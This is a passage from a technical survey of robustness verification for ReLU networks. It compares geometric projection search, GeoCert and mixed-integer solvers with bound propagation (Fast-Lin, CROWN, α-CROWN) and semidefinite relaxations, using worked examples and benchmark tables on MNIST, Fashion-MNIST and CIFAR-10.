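FGP therefore opens every region along the line unless it stops earlier with another verdict. The prediction first changes at some point on the line, where the margin over another class is zero, so the decision hyperplane of that region passes within ε of x. FGP ends with "not robust" or "unknown" whenever it finds such a hyperplane, so it can't return "robust" if q exists.

The proof works because FGP never overestimates a distance. An underestimate can make it search unnecessary regions or treat a harmless decision hyperplane as a possible source of adversarial examples, but it never makes FGP skip a region.

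### The source of "unknown"

FGP returns "unknown" only when a decision hyperplane comes within ε of the input and the projection onto it is not a valid adversarial example. In that case, the hyperplane's real facet may lie outside the ball, as in the run with ε = 0.55, or it may enter the ball somewhere other than at the projection.

The input x = (0.7, 0.2) illustrates a facet inside the ball. The nearest point of the decision boundary is the corner (1, 0), at a distance of 0.361. FGP projects x onto three decision hyperplanes, which gives (0.95, −0.05) for the upper right quadrant, (1, 0.2) for the lower right and (0.7, −1) for the upper left. The network assigns class A to all three points. FGP can't return "not robust" for this input at any ε, because the boundary bends towards x and no projection lands on the corner. An ordinary attack would find an adversarial example immediately if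 ε were large.

FGP also returns "unknown" if p violates the limits on pixel values. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, include these limits when they compute the distance to a hyperplane. The exact formula for the distance then no longer applies, so they solve a convex problem in one variable instead. They do this only for the hyperplanes that are nearest by the original formula. Their certified radii grew by 20% on average. Using the same distances in FGP would avoid some of its "unknown" results.

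The activation hyperplanes also matter, though less directly. Some of them do not touch the current region, and flipping such a neuron gives a pattern that no input produces. FGP queues these patterns because it does not check for them. Processing them takes time, and a pattern without any inputs can still have a decision hyperplane close to x and so trigger an "unknown". *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Xu, Vaughan and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by solving a linear program for each neuron to test whether the flipped region exists. In its two-dimensional example with one layer of 20 neurons, only 4 of the 20 hyperplanes bound the region where the search starts. The test ensures that the search visits only neighbours that exist, but it requires a linear programming solver, which FGP does not need.

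Fromherz and colleagues suggest that FGP could also call a solver only for doubtful decision hyperplanes. In the run with ε = 0.55, one quadratic program would give the distance 0.640 and change the result from "unknown" to "robust". This version would be complete but slower, and they did not build it.

### Batching, full search and certified radii

Processing a region takes only matrix products and dot products, so a graphics processor can handle many regions at once. Fromherz and colleagues took 10 to 100 patterns off the queue at a time, which made the search up to twice as fast on large examples. They also computed the first layer's hyperplanes once for all inputs, since these don't depend on any earlier neurons.

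FGP can also record a doubtful decision hyperplane and keep searching instead of stopping there. It returns "not robust" if it later finds a real adversarial example, and "unknown" if the queue empties first. The full search can therefore identify more non-robust inputs, but it never proves an additional input robust, so it can't raise verified accuracy.

On four MNIST networks with 100 images each, the full search lowered the number of "unknown" answers from 40 to 15. Median times stayed the same on the two easier networks and rose by about a quarter on the third and a half on the fourth. The published comparison lists only the unknowns and the median times, so some of the 25 images no longer counted as "unknown" may have timed out during the longer search instead of getting a verdict.

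To certify a radius instead of testing a fixed ε, FGP sorts its queue by distance, as GeoCert does. It keeps a bound β, which starts at 0. At each step it takes the hyperplane at the front of the queue and raises β to that hyperplane's distance if the distance is larger. It stops at the first decision hyperplane that would have produced "unknown" or "not robust", and returns β. Throughout the search, FGP has opened all regions closer than β and found no adversarial example there.

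In the two-neuron example, FGP processes the horizontal axis first, which raises the lower bound β to 0.5. It then searches the lower right quadrant and finds the decision line at distance 0.4, which goes to the front of the queue. The bound stays at 0.5, which FGP has already proved, and the search stops because the projection (1, 0.5) is not adversarial. The certified radius is therefore 0.5, which is 79% of the true radius of 0.636. More time would not improve this result, whereas GeoCert continues until it finds the exact radius. If the last projection is a real adversarial example, FGP's bound equals the true radius.

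### Results on adversarially trained networks

Fromherz and colleagues ran GeoCert, the mixed-integer solver of Tjeng and colleagues, and FGP with full search on the same 100 test images per network, with a limit of 120 seconds per image. The four MNIST networks below were adversarially trained, which means they learned to classify images correctly after an attack had altered them. The attack could move an image by up to 2.5 in ℓ2, ten times the ε of 0.25 used for verification.

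| Hidden layers | FGP: robust / not robust / unknown / time-out | FGP median | GeoCert: robust / not robust / time-out | GeoCert median | Verified accuracy, FGP | Verified accuracy, GeoCert | Attack upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 20 | 87 / 8 / 4 / 1 | 0.012 s | 82 / 9 / 9 | 10.99 s | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| 6 × 20 | 79 / 9 / 5 / 7 | 0.174 s | 49 / 9 / 42 | 78.93 s | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.85 |
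| 9 × 20 | 44 / 16 / 3 / 37 | 7.389 s | 10 / 10 / 80 | over 120 s | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| 3 × 40 | 54 / 6 / 3 / 37 | 6.712 s | 16 / 11 / 73 | over 120 s | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.89 |

On the smallest network, FGP was about 900 times faster than GeoCert and about 8,000 times faster than the mixed-integer solver, which had a median runtime of 97.02 seconds. Croce and colleagues also gave the mixed-integer solver 120 seconds per image, but dropped it from their ℓ2 tests because it almost always reached the limit.

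Fromherz and colleagues summarise the speedup as two to three orders of magnitude over GeoCert and at least four over the mixed-integer solver. The medians support the GeoCert figure on the networks with three and six layers of 20 neurons. On the last two networks, GeoCert's median exceeds 120 seconds by an unknown amount, so the table shows only that the speedup is at least 16-fold and 18-fold, respectively. The only exact factor for the mixed-integer solver, 8,000, is slightly less than four orders of magnitude. In every other comparison that solver never finished, so the table gives only a lower limit.

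The table also shows that FGP becomes much slower on wider and deeper networks. Going from 20 to 40 neurons per layer raised its time-outs from 1 to 37 and its median time more than 500-fold. Tripling the number of layers had about the same effect. FGP reduces the computation needed for each region, but it still has to check every region that the ball reaches and some that it doesn't. On the nine-layer network, the attack found no adversarial example for any of the 40 undecided images, so the true robust accuracy could be anywhere between 0.42 and 0.82.

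FGP lost little precision by giving up exact facets. Fromherz and colleagues report that, with full search, it matched GeoCert wherever GeoCert finished, except on three non-robust images for the network with three layers of 40 neurons. But in their table, GeoCert found 11 non-robust images for that network and FGP only 6, so FGP missed at least five. The count of three can be right only if it leaves out images on which FGP timed out.

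The low number of unknowns is probably partly due to the choice of ε. Training against changes ten times as large as ε tends to push decision boundaries far from the ball, and FGP can return "unknown" only when a decision hyperplane enters the ball. In the two-neuron example, this becomes possible at a radius of 0.5, or 79% of the true radius. Values of ε closer to the images' true radii would be a harder test of FGP's precision.

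### Training that keeps hyperplanes away

An adversarially trained network can be robust and still slow to verify, because hyperplanes that don't affect the decision may cross the ball. Each neuron whose hyperplane does not cross the ball halves the maximum number of activation patterns to search.

Maximum-margin regularisation, introduced by Croce and colleagues, adds a penalty to the training loss for hyperplanes that come too close. Let d_B be the distance from a training image x to the nearest activation hyperplane of its region, and d_D the distance to the nearest decision hyperplane, counted as negative if the network misclassifies x. The penalty is

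max(0, 1 − d_B/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D/γ_D),

where γ_B and γ_D are the distances that the training aims for. In the two-neuron example, d_B = 0.5 and d_D = 0.636, so with both targets at 1 the penalty is 0.5 + 0.364 = 0.864. In practice, the penalty averages over several of the nearest hyperplanes, so that each training step moves more of them.

The same two distances give a certificate without any search. If d_B is smaller than d_D, the network is robust up to d_B, because it is linear within that distance and has no decision boundary there. If d_D is smaller, it is the exact robustness radius. For a German traffic sign classifier with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons, d_D was smaller on more than 99% of test images after training with the penalty, compared with about 1% after ordinary training. Croce and colleagues could therefore compute exact ℓ2 radii for 12,596 images in 1,701 seconds.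 On 18.5% of the test set, the distance to the adversarial example found by the Carlini–Wagner attack was at least 10% larger than the true radius.

This success did not extend to other data. On MNIST, the same kind of network met the condition for only 0.2% of images, and convolutional networks almost never met it. Croce and colleagues therefore also checked up to five neighbouring regions per image, in order of distance. FGP later did much the same without that limit. On the MNIST network, the extra regions raised the average certified radius from 0.22 to 0.29, but an approximate verifier by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, based on linear programming, reached 0.69. Checking a few regions is therefore not enough to beat a good approximation when many hyperplanes pass close to the input.

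The penalty on activation hyperplanes can increase the radius a verifier certifies even when it does not make the network harder to attack. Croce and colleagues trained a second version of the MNIST network with only the decision term. The Carlini–Wagner attack needed an average distance of 1.69 against both versions, but Wong and Kolter's verifier certified an average radius of 0.69 with the full penalty and 0.35 with the decision term alone. The full penalty reduced accuracy, with a test error of 1.51% instead of 0.93%.

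ReLU-stability training, by Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, works on the bounds l and u that determine whether a neuron is stable. Since a count of unstable neurons has no useful gradient, the training uses a smooth substitute and adds

−tanh(1 + l·u)

for each neuron. This term is close to −1 when l and u have the same sign and are far from zero, and close to 1 when they lie far apart on opposite sides of zero. The bounds come from interval arithmetic, which may count a stable neuron as unstable but never the reverse.

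Xiao and colleagues report results only for ℓ∞ and the mixed-integer solver. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, a large weight on the stability term reduced the number of unstable neurons by 84% and made verification 65 times faster, but lowered accuracy by one percentage point. Smaller weights made verification 4 to 13 times faster and lowered accuracy by less than half a point. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the share of images classified correctly and proved robust within two minutes rose from 7% to 20%. Ordinary accuracy fell from 51% to 40% and accuracy under attack from 31% to 27%, so the network became easier to verify but probably not more robust.

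Training a neuron to be stable on a box also helps in ℓ2 when the neuron spreads its weights over many inputs. Fromherz and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network for stability up to 8/255 and then verified it on ℓ2 balls of radius 0.1. Each first-layer neuron in this network has 48 inputs. If 8/255 is the half-width of a box, as in the original method, then the hyperplane of a neuron that is stable on the box lies at an ℓ2 distance of at least 8/255 times ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ from the box's center, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. This bound is 0.22 if all 48 weights are equally large, more than twice the ball's radius, but only about 0.03 if one weight is much larger than the rest.

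FGP benefited from both kinds of training. The Fashion-MNIST networks below, which classify small pictures of clothing, were trained with maximum-margin regularisation and verified at ε = 0.25. The convolutional network was trained for ReLU stability.

| Network | Hidden neurons | FGP: robust / not robust / unknown / time-out | FGP median | GeoCert: time-outs | Verified accuracy, FGP | Attack upper bound |
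|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 4 × 200 | 800 | 81 / 14 / 4 / 1 | 0.025 s | 41 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 6 × 200 | 1,200 | 66 / 12 / 3 / 19 | 0.087 s | 67 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 20 × 100 | 2,000 | 86 / 7 / 7 / 0 | 0.057 s | 50 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | about 6,200 | 86 / 14 / 0 / 0 | 0.058 s | not supported | 0.27 | 0.27 |

FGP finished every image on the 2,000-neuron network but timed out on 37 for the adversarially trained 120-neuron network. The datasets differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, but it rules out size as the main obstacle. Across all eight networks, FGP answered "unknown" 29 times in 800 runs and timed out 102 times, so more than three quarters of its undecided cases came from timeouts rather than imprecise projections.

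The convolutional network misclassified 59 of the 86 images that FGP proved robust, so the result is less impressive than it looks. Croce and colleagues used the same architecture and ε on the full CIFAR-10 test set, where Wong and Kolter's approximate verifier proved a verified accuracy of 47% for a network trained with maximum-margin regularisation plus adversarial training, and 51% for one trained with Wong and Kolter's own method. Training the network until an exact-style search could finish made it lose far more correct answers than the approximate verifier left unproved.

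### Certified radii compared with Fast-Lin

Fromherz and colleagues tested the radius version of FGP against Fast-Lin, an approximate verifier by Weng and colleagues that passes linear bounds through the layers. They used three larger Fashion-MNIST networks trained without regularisation for verifiability. FGP ran for 60 seconds per image and rarely finished its search, while Fast-Lin always finished in under 2 seconds.

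| Hidden layers | FGP mean radius | Fast-Lin mean radius | Median of Fast-Lin radius ÷ FGP radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 500 | 0.124 | 0.078 | 0.329 |
| 5 × 500 | 0.134 | 0.092 | 0.693 |
| 3 × 1,000 | 0.083 | 0.021 | 0.035 |

The paper summarizes FGP's bounds as 3 to 25 times larger than Fast-Lin's. The median ratios fit this summary on two of the networks, where they correspond to factors of about 3 and 29. On the network with five layers of 500 neurons, the median ratio of 0.693 corresponds to a factor of only 1.4. The mean radii show smaller gains, between 1.5 and 4 times. Means and medians differ so much because the images on which Fast-Lin does well raise its average considerably, while it certifies almost nothing on many others.

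These ratios compare two lower bounds, so they don't measure precision against the true radius. FGP found the exact radius for only four images. Fast-Lin certified between 4% and 15% of that radius on three of them, with the four-layer network, and 0.8% on the fourth, with the widest network. This sample is small and includes only images for which FGP's search happened to end on a real adversarial example. The results still show that fast linear bounds can be very loose in ℓ2 on wide networks.

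FGP was more precise than Fast-Lin but took at least 30 times as long. Its mean radius never exceeded 0.134, about half the ε of 0.25 used in the other experiments. On networks of this size without special training, neither method could have proved robustness at 0.25 for a typical image.

### Comparisons since 2021

All these measurements date from 2020 and compare FGP with tools from 2017 to 2019. Two of FGP's developers soon judged it too slow for larger networks. In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) list it among methods that need a lot of computation even on small models and take several orders of magnitude longer than a single run of the network. On moderately large convolutional networks, they write, such methods run out of time or memory. FGP was quick on the CIFAR-10 network, but only because that network had been heavily trained for stability. Leino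 and colleagues turned instead to networks with a small Lipschitz constant, which can be verified without a search.

Their timing experiments covered three other certification methods but not FGP. No direct comparison seems to have been published between FGP and bound propagation on a graphics processor, the technique behind many later verifiers. FGP's advantage over GeoCert and the mixed-integer solver doesn't establish whether it would still be competitive. Both FGP and bound propagation consist mostly of matrix products, so FGP would lose the advantage it gained by avoiding a solver. The outcome would depend on how many regions the ball reaches and how loose the linear bounds are over the same ball.

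## Linear bounds and why they fit a box better than a ball

Bound propagation avoids searching through activation regions by enclosing every unstable ReLU between two straight lines that hold whether the neuron is active or not. One linear function then bounds the margin from below over the whole ball. Weng and colleagues used this idea in Fast-Lin, and CROWN and α-CROWN later refined it. None of the three verifiers splits the problem into cases, so the number of regions the ball touches affects how much they can prove but not how long they take.

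### Intervals, lines and the backward pass

Bound propagation, like the mixed-integer method, starts from bounds l ≤ z ≤ u on each neuron. For a first-layer neuron with weights w and bias b, the exact bounds over the ball are w·x + b ± ε‖w‖₂.

Stable neurons need no approximation. For an unstable neuron, two lines enclose the ReLU on the interval:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α between 0 and 1.

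The upper line is the top side of the triangle that the mixed-integer solver uses. The lower line passes through the origin with a slope α that the verifier can set.

The verifier then works backwards from the margin:

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs plus a constant.
2. Replace each output that has a positive weight by its lower line, and each output that has a negative weight by its upper line. The result is never above the margin.
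3. Insert the layer's own weights and biases, which gives a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. Go back to step 2 until only the input is left.

This produces a linear function g·x′ + h of the input x′ that lies below the margin everywhere on the ball. Its minimum there is

g·x + h − ε‖g‖₂.

For the ℓ∞ box, the sum of absolute values ‖g‖₁ replaces ‖g‖₂. For a general ℓp ball, Hölder's inequality gives the dual norm ‖g‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018), which introduced CROWN, proves the linear bound and this formula for every p ≥ 1. Some point in the set always attains the minimum, so the last step is exact in every norm.

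The verifier computes intervals for deeper layers with the same procedure, but bounds a neuron's value instead of the margin. It bounds all neurons of the second layer, then all of the third, and so on. For m layers of n neurons each, the total time grows as m²n³.

Changing the norm changes only the dual-norm formula, so these verifiers are about equally fast for balls and boxes. On an MNIST network with two layers of 1,024 neurons, Fast-Lin took 0.13 seconds per image for ℓ2 and 0.16 seconds for ℓ∞. A method based on linear programming took 195 seconds for ℓ2 and 21 seconds for ℓ∞. For ℓ2, Fast-Lin was about 1,500 times faster than the linear programming method, but its certified radius was 16% smaller.

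### Choosing the lower slope

Fast-Lin gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, u/(u − l). Weng and colleagues point out that Wong and Kolter's verifier computes the same bounds for each layer under a particular choice in its dual linear program.

CROWN sets α to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. Zhang and colleagues found that this raised the average certified radius by 21% on a four-layer MNIST network and by 26% on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, for both ℓ2 and ℓ∞. They reported a slowdown of less than a factor of two, although their measurements range from 1.7 to 2.3.

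α-CROWN treats the slopes as variables and adjusts them by gradient steps to raise the final bound. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line, so the verifier can stop after any step and still have a sound result. *Fast and Complete* (2020) introduced this procedure to speed up branch and bound. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, describe the resulting bounds as competitive with those from linear programming.

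The two-neuron network shows all of this on a small scale. Its margin is 1 − ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), the input is (0.6, 0.5), and ε = 0.55 is a distance at which projection search answered "unknown". Here x₁ lies between 0.05 and 1.15, so the first neuron is stable and ReLU(x₁) = x₁. The second neuron is unstable, because x₂ lies between −0.05 and 1.05. Its output has a positive weight, so the verifier needs its lower line, and CROWN chooses α = 1. The linear bound is therefore 1 − x₁ + x₂. It equals 0.9 at the input, and its coefficients (−1, 1) have length √2, so the margin on the ball is at least

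0.9 − 0.55·√2 ≈ 0.12.

The lower bound of 0.12 proves robustness and equals the true minimum. Fast-Lin's slope of 0.95 gives a slightly lower bound of 0.117, which is still enough. A slope of 0 would give −0.15, which is too low to prove robustness. With α = 1, the verifier can certify radii up to about 0.633, compared with a true radius of 0.636.

CROWN's rule is a heuristic, so it doesn't always choose the best slope. At the input (0.7, 0.2), where the nearest point of the decision boundary is the corner (1, 0), the true radius is 0.361. For ε = 0.355, CROWN again sets α = 1 and gets a bound of −0.002, so it fails to certify this radius. Fast-Lin certifies it with a slope of 0.78, which gives a bound of 0.006. The best slope is 0.68, which gives 0.007. If α-CROWN finds the best slope for each ε, it certifies every radius below the true one, because tilting the lower line lets the linear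 bound follow the bend in the boundary.

### A hundred neurons on a ball

The linear layers introduce no error either, as Akinwande and colleagues note for this whole family of methods, so any loss must arise where lines replace ReLUs. Each line has to hold over its neuron's whole interval. Together, the lines hold over the box containing every combination of values from these intervals, even if most of those combinations can't occur.

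Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, illustrate the effect with the function

f(x) = −Σ ReLU(xᵢ)

on the unit ball around the origin. They draw the case of two neurons, but the loss is easier to see with many. For n neurons, f is lowest when all coordinates equal 1/√n, so the true minimum is −√n. With n = 100, each coordinate is 0.1 and the minimum is −10.

Each xᵢ ranges from −1 to 1, so the upper line is (xᵢ + 1)/2. All the weights are negative, so the verifier uses only upper lines and obtains

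f(x) ≥ −½·Σxᵢ − n/2.

The coefficients form a vector of length √n/2. Subtracting this length from the constant gives the minimum over the ball:

−√n/2 − n/2 = −(√n + n)/2.

For n = 100 this is −55, far below the true minimum of −10. Over the unit box, the linear bound falls to −50 − 50 = −100. This is also the true minimum, since f equals −100 at the corner where every coordinate is 1.

The difference comes from where the lines touch the ReLUs. The upper line exceeds ReLU(xᵢ) by (1 − |xᵢ|)/2, which is zero only at the two ends of the interval. Over all n ReLUs, the excess adds up to (n − ‖x‖₁)/2. At a corner of the box, ‖x‖₁ is n and the excess is zero. In the ball, one coordinate can reach 1 only if all the others are 0, and ‖x‖₁ is at most √n. The excess is therefore at least (n − √n)/2, or 45 for n = 100, which is the distance between −55 and −10.

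Optimising α can't help here, because the bound uses no lower line. A different upper line wouldn't help either, because any line on or above the ReLU at −1 and 1 is at least ½ at 0. With a hundred such lines, the bound at the origin is −50 or lower, although f is 0 there.

Chiu and colleagues describe the loss as a factor of up to √n. In this example, that factor applies to the constant term. With the same coefficients of −½, a constant of −5 instead of −50 would still be valid on the ball. Finding such constants requires constraints that tie the neurons together. The whole bound is too low by a factor of (1 + √n)/2, or 5.5 for a hundred neurons. If we add 1 to f and treat the result as a margin, the true ℓ2 radius is 0.1 and the linear bounds certify 0.018, a precision of 18%. Checking only the enclosing box would certify 0.01, so using the real ball in the last step increases the certified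 radius by less than a factor of two.

Loose intervals can cause a loss that looks similar. Chiu and colleagues also work through a network whose output is −ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁) near the input (1, 1), with ε = 1. The true minimum is −√2. For simplicity they compute the intervals by interval arithmetic, which gives both differences a range of −2 to 2, and the resulting linear bound is −2. The backward pass would give the exact range, −√2 to √2. The linear bound would then equal the true minimum, because when one difference is at the top of its interval, the other is at the bottom, and both upper lines touch their ReLUs.

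### The argument that ℓ2 is harder

Chiu and colleagues use the enclosing box to explain why bound propagation works well for ℓ∞ and poorly for ℓ2, and in particular why α-CROWN proved very few images robust on most of their networks. Some premises of their argument are stronger than others.

Bounding each neuron with separate lines loses nothing over a box of neuron values, for any weighted sum of ReLUs. In a box, each neuron can take its worst value regardless of the others. For an unstable neuron with a negative weight, that value is its upper bound u, where the upper line touches the ReLU. For one with a positive weight, the lowest possible output is 0, which the lower line with slope 0 matches. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates two kinds of loss. Functional loss comes from the choice of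 lines over a given set, and α-CROWN has none over a box. Geometric loss comes from using a set that is too large.

The 2025 paper credits the box result to Hadi Salman and colleagues, who showed that these lines are essentially optimal for each neuron when the input set is a box. Even optimal lines can give loose bounds. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, they brought the known verifiers based on linear relaxations into one framework and used more than 22 CPU-years of computation to find the best bounds possible within it. These bounds did not significantly narrow the gap between existing verifiers and attacks on MNIST and CIFAR networks, so better lines would have helped little and left a large gap. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) qualifies this result with a tighter relaxation for single neurons that gets past the barrier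 without linking several neurons.

Bound propagation methods such as Fast-Lin, CROWN and α-CROWN build their lines over a box, whatever the shape of the input set, because each line depends only on its own neuron's interval.

The size of the loss then follows from the distance to the corners of the ball's enclosing box, which is √n times the ball's radius. This factor of √n is the worst case. A weight matrix usually stretches the ball into an ellipsoid, and the corners of the ellipsoid's enclosing box are less than √n times as far from the center as the end of its longest semi-axis. Chiu and colleagues show in the 2026 paper that if the semi-axes d₁, …, dₙ lie along the coordinate axes, the factor is ‖d‖₂ divided by the largest dᵢ. For a hundred equal semi-axes it is 10, but if one is ten times as long as the other 99, it is only about 1.4.

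The comparison with ℓ∞ also assumes that an ℓ∞ box of inputs produces a box of neuron values. This is true if each neuron depends on a single input, as in the hundred-neuron example, but weights normally mix the inputs. Suppose two neurons have the values (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2, and the output is again minus the sum of their ReLUs. These weights rotate and reflect the plane without stretching it, so the unit ball stays a unit ball, with a true minimum of −1.41 and a linear bound of −1.71. The unit box becomes a square standing on one corner. Each neuron can reach √2, but not both at once, so the true minimum is still −1.41, while the linear bound drops to −2.12. With these weights, bound propagation loses more on the box than on the ball.

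The geometric argument shows that bound propagation can be very loose on a ball, but not that it must be looser on a ball than on a box for a given network.

### Fast-Lin in both norms

Weng and colleagues tested Fast-Lin in both norms on the same networks, using 100 images and random target classes. The table shows how far Fast-Lin's average certified radius fell below the average from linear programming, and the ratio of Fast-Lin's average to the average distance at which an attack succeeded.

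| Network (layers × neurons) | Shortfall, ℓ∞ | Shortfall, ℓ2 | Share of attack distance, ℓ∞ | Share of attack distance, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 × 20 | 3.2% | 31.6% | 38% | 52% |
| MNIST, 3 × 20 | 6.9% | 34.4% | 28% | 38% |
| MNIST, 2 × 1,024 | 8.9% | 15.8% | 24% | 34% |
| MNIST, 3 × 1,024 | 8.7% | 11.7% | 15% | 22% |
| MNIST, 4 × 1,024 | – | – | 6.3% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 × 2,048 | – | – | 7.2% | 8.1% |
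| CIFAR-10, 6 × 2,048 | – | – | 4.8% | 5.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 7 × 1,024 | – | – | 6.1% | 6.1% |

The shortfalls support the view that simple linear bounds fit boxes better than balls. On the two smallest networks, Fast-Lin's radius was within 7% of linear programming's for ℓ∞ but about a third smaller for ℓ2. The full linear program was impractical to solve on the networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, so the comparison there uses a weaker version and probably understates the shortfall in both norms.

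Fast-Lin certified a larger share of the attack distance for ℓ2 than for ℓ∞ on seven of the eight networks and about the same share on the eighth, which suggests the opposite. The attacks could explain part of this difference, if the ℓ∞ attack overestimated the true radius by more than the ℓ2 attack did. However, the exact solver Reluplex computed the true ℓ∞ radii for the two smallest networks, and Fast-Lin's precision against those radii was 40% and 34%. For ℓ2, Fast-Lin certified 52% and 38% of the attack distance on these networks, and its precision was at least that high because an attack never succeeds at a distance below the true radius. Jordan and colleagues also found Fast-Lip more precise for ℓ2 than for ℓ∞ on their two small networks.

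The two halves of the table are compatible. Linear programming improves on Fast-Lin more for ℓ2 than for ℓ∞, so Fast-Lin falls further short of the best bound the triangle relaxation can prove in ℓ2. The relaxation itself may still be at least as imprecise for the box as for the ball once the weights have mixed the inputs. Measured by certified radii, bound propagation on these networks was no less precise for ℓ2 than for ℓ∞. The rapid loss of precision with depth in both norms is more striking.

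### When the loss disappears

All of the loss comes from unstable neurons, and a neuron that is barely unstable contributes little. The upper line is furthest above the ReLU at z = 0, where the excess is u·|l|/(u − l). In the two-neuron example at ε = 0.63, x₁ ranges from −0.03 to 1.23, so the excess is at most 0.03. This is why the certified radius is so close to the true one.

Moving the centre of the ball in the hundred-neuron example shows the transition. If every coordinate of the centre is t instead of 0, with t between 0 and 1, the intervals run from t − 1 to t + 1. The true minimum is −(nt + √n) and the linear bound is −(1 + t)(n + √n)/2, so the loss is

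(1 − t)(n − √n)/2.

It falls from 45 at t = 0 to 22.5 at t = 0.5 and 4.5 at t = 0.9. At t = 1, every neuron is stable and the bound is exact. Over the corresponding box, the bound is exact for every t.

Reducing ε has a similar effect for most inputs. Fewer neurons are unstable on a smaller ball, and those that are still unstable have shorter intervals. Once ε is below the distance from the input to the nearest activation hyperplane, the network is linear on the ball and the bound is exact. The exceptions are inputs that lie on many of these hyperplanes, such as the origin in the hundred-neuron example, where all the neurons stay unstable however small the ball is. There, the loss and the true change in the output both shrink in proportion to ε, so the bound on that change remains 5.5 times too large.

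The loss grows with the ball's radius because more neurons become unstable and each triangle gets wider. Chiu and colleagues (2026) cite both reasons to explain why bound propagation usually becomes less effective at larger radii, even when a verifier combines it with branch and bound.

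## Bounds that constrain the neurons of a layer together

In the hundred-neuron example, the linear bound was −55 instead of −10 because each upper line had to allow for its own neuron reaching 1, although the ball lets only one neuron reach 1 at a time. A verifier can avoid this loss of precision by using constraints that cover several neurons at once. Semidefinite programming (SDP), a form of convex optimisation over matrices, makes such constraints possible. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) uses SDP to build a relaxation for ReLU networks of any depth.

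### Products of neuron values

If z is a neuron's value before the ReLU and y its value afterwards, then y = max(z, 0) holds exactly when

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y·(y − z) = 0

The equation holds only if y is 0 or z, and the inequalities rule out the smaller of the two. The products y² and yz make this problem hard to solve, so the relaxation replaces every product of two quantities in the network with a separate variable. These variables form a symmetric matrix P with one row for the number 1, one for each pixel and one for each neuron. All the ReLU conditions are linear in the entries of P, and so is the ball constraint Σⱼ (x′ⱼ − xⱼ)² ≤ ε², because it contains only pixel values and their squares.

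In a real network, P = vvᵀ for a single vector v of values. This condition isn't convex, so the relaxation replaces it with the weaker condition that P is positive semidefinite, meaning aᵀPa ≥ 0 for every vector a. Every matrix vvᵀ satisfies the weaker condition because aᵀvvᵀa = (aᵀv)² ≥ 0, so the relaxed minimum is a sound lower bound on the margin.

The hundred-neuron example shows how much of the ball this keeps. Let Xᵢ and Yᵢ be the entries of P that stand for xᵢ² and yᵢ². The ReLU equation makes Yᵢ equal to the entry for xᵢyᵢ. In a positive semidefinite matrix that entry is at most √(XᵢYᵢ), so Yᵢ ≤ Xᵢ. The matrix condition also gives yᵢ² ≤ Yᵢ. Together with the ball constraint, this means

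Σ yᵢ² ≤ Σ Yᵢ ≤ Σ Xᵢ ≤ 1.

A hundred numbers whose squares add up to at most 1 have a sum of at most 10. The SDP relaxation therefore gives −10, the true minimum.

Joint constraints can also tighten bounds on a box, so their advantage is not specific to ℓ2. Raghunathan and colleagues consider two neurons, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂), whose sum is at most 2 on the box of half-width 1. The triangle relaxation gives a bound of 3, and the SDP relaxation gives 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41. For n inputs and n neurons with random weights of ±1, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the linear-programming bound on the sum of the neurons grows at least as fast as n², while the SDP bound almost always grows no faster than n^1.5.

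For a single neuron, the SDP relaxation can be slightly looser than the triangle. If z can range from −1 to 2, the triangle allows y to reach 0.67 at z = 0, while the SDP relaxation allows 0.71. Interval constraints therefore remain useful. When Raghunathan and colleagues left them out of the hidden layers, the relaxation failed to certify more than 90% of the images.

### The cost of the matrix

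An MNIST network with 200 hidden neurons needs a matrix with almost a thousand rows and about a million entries. Chiu and Zhang (2022) point out in *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* that the worst-case running time of a standard solver grows with the sixth power of the number of rows. Raghunathan and colleagues needed about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, compared with 5 minutes for linear programming. They tested only ℓ∞. On an adversarially trained network with 350 hidden neurons, their relaxation left 18% of the test images uncertified at ε = 0.1. Linear programming with the same interval bounds certified none. An attack succeeded on 9% of the images.

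Chiu and Zhang reduce the number of variables by writing P as UUᵀ, where U has as many rows as P but at most ten columns. Any matrix of this form is positive semidefinite, so the solver doesn't have to enforce that condition. For the network with 200 neurons, the solver adjusts about 10,000 variables instead of half a million.

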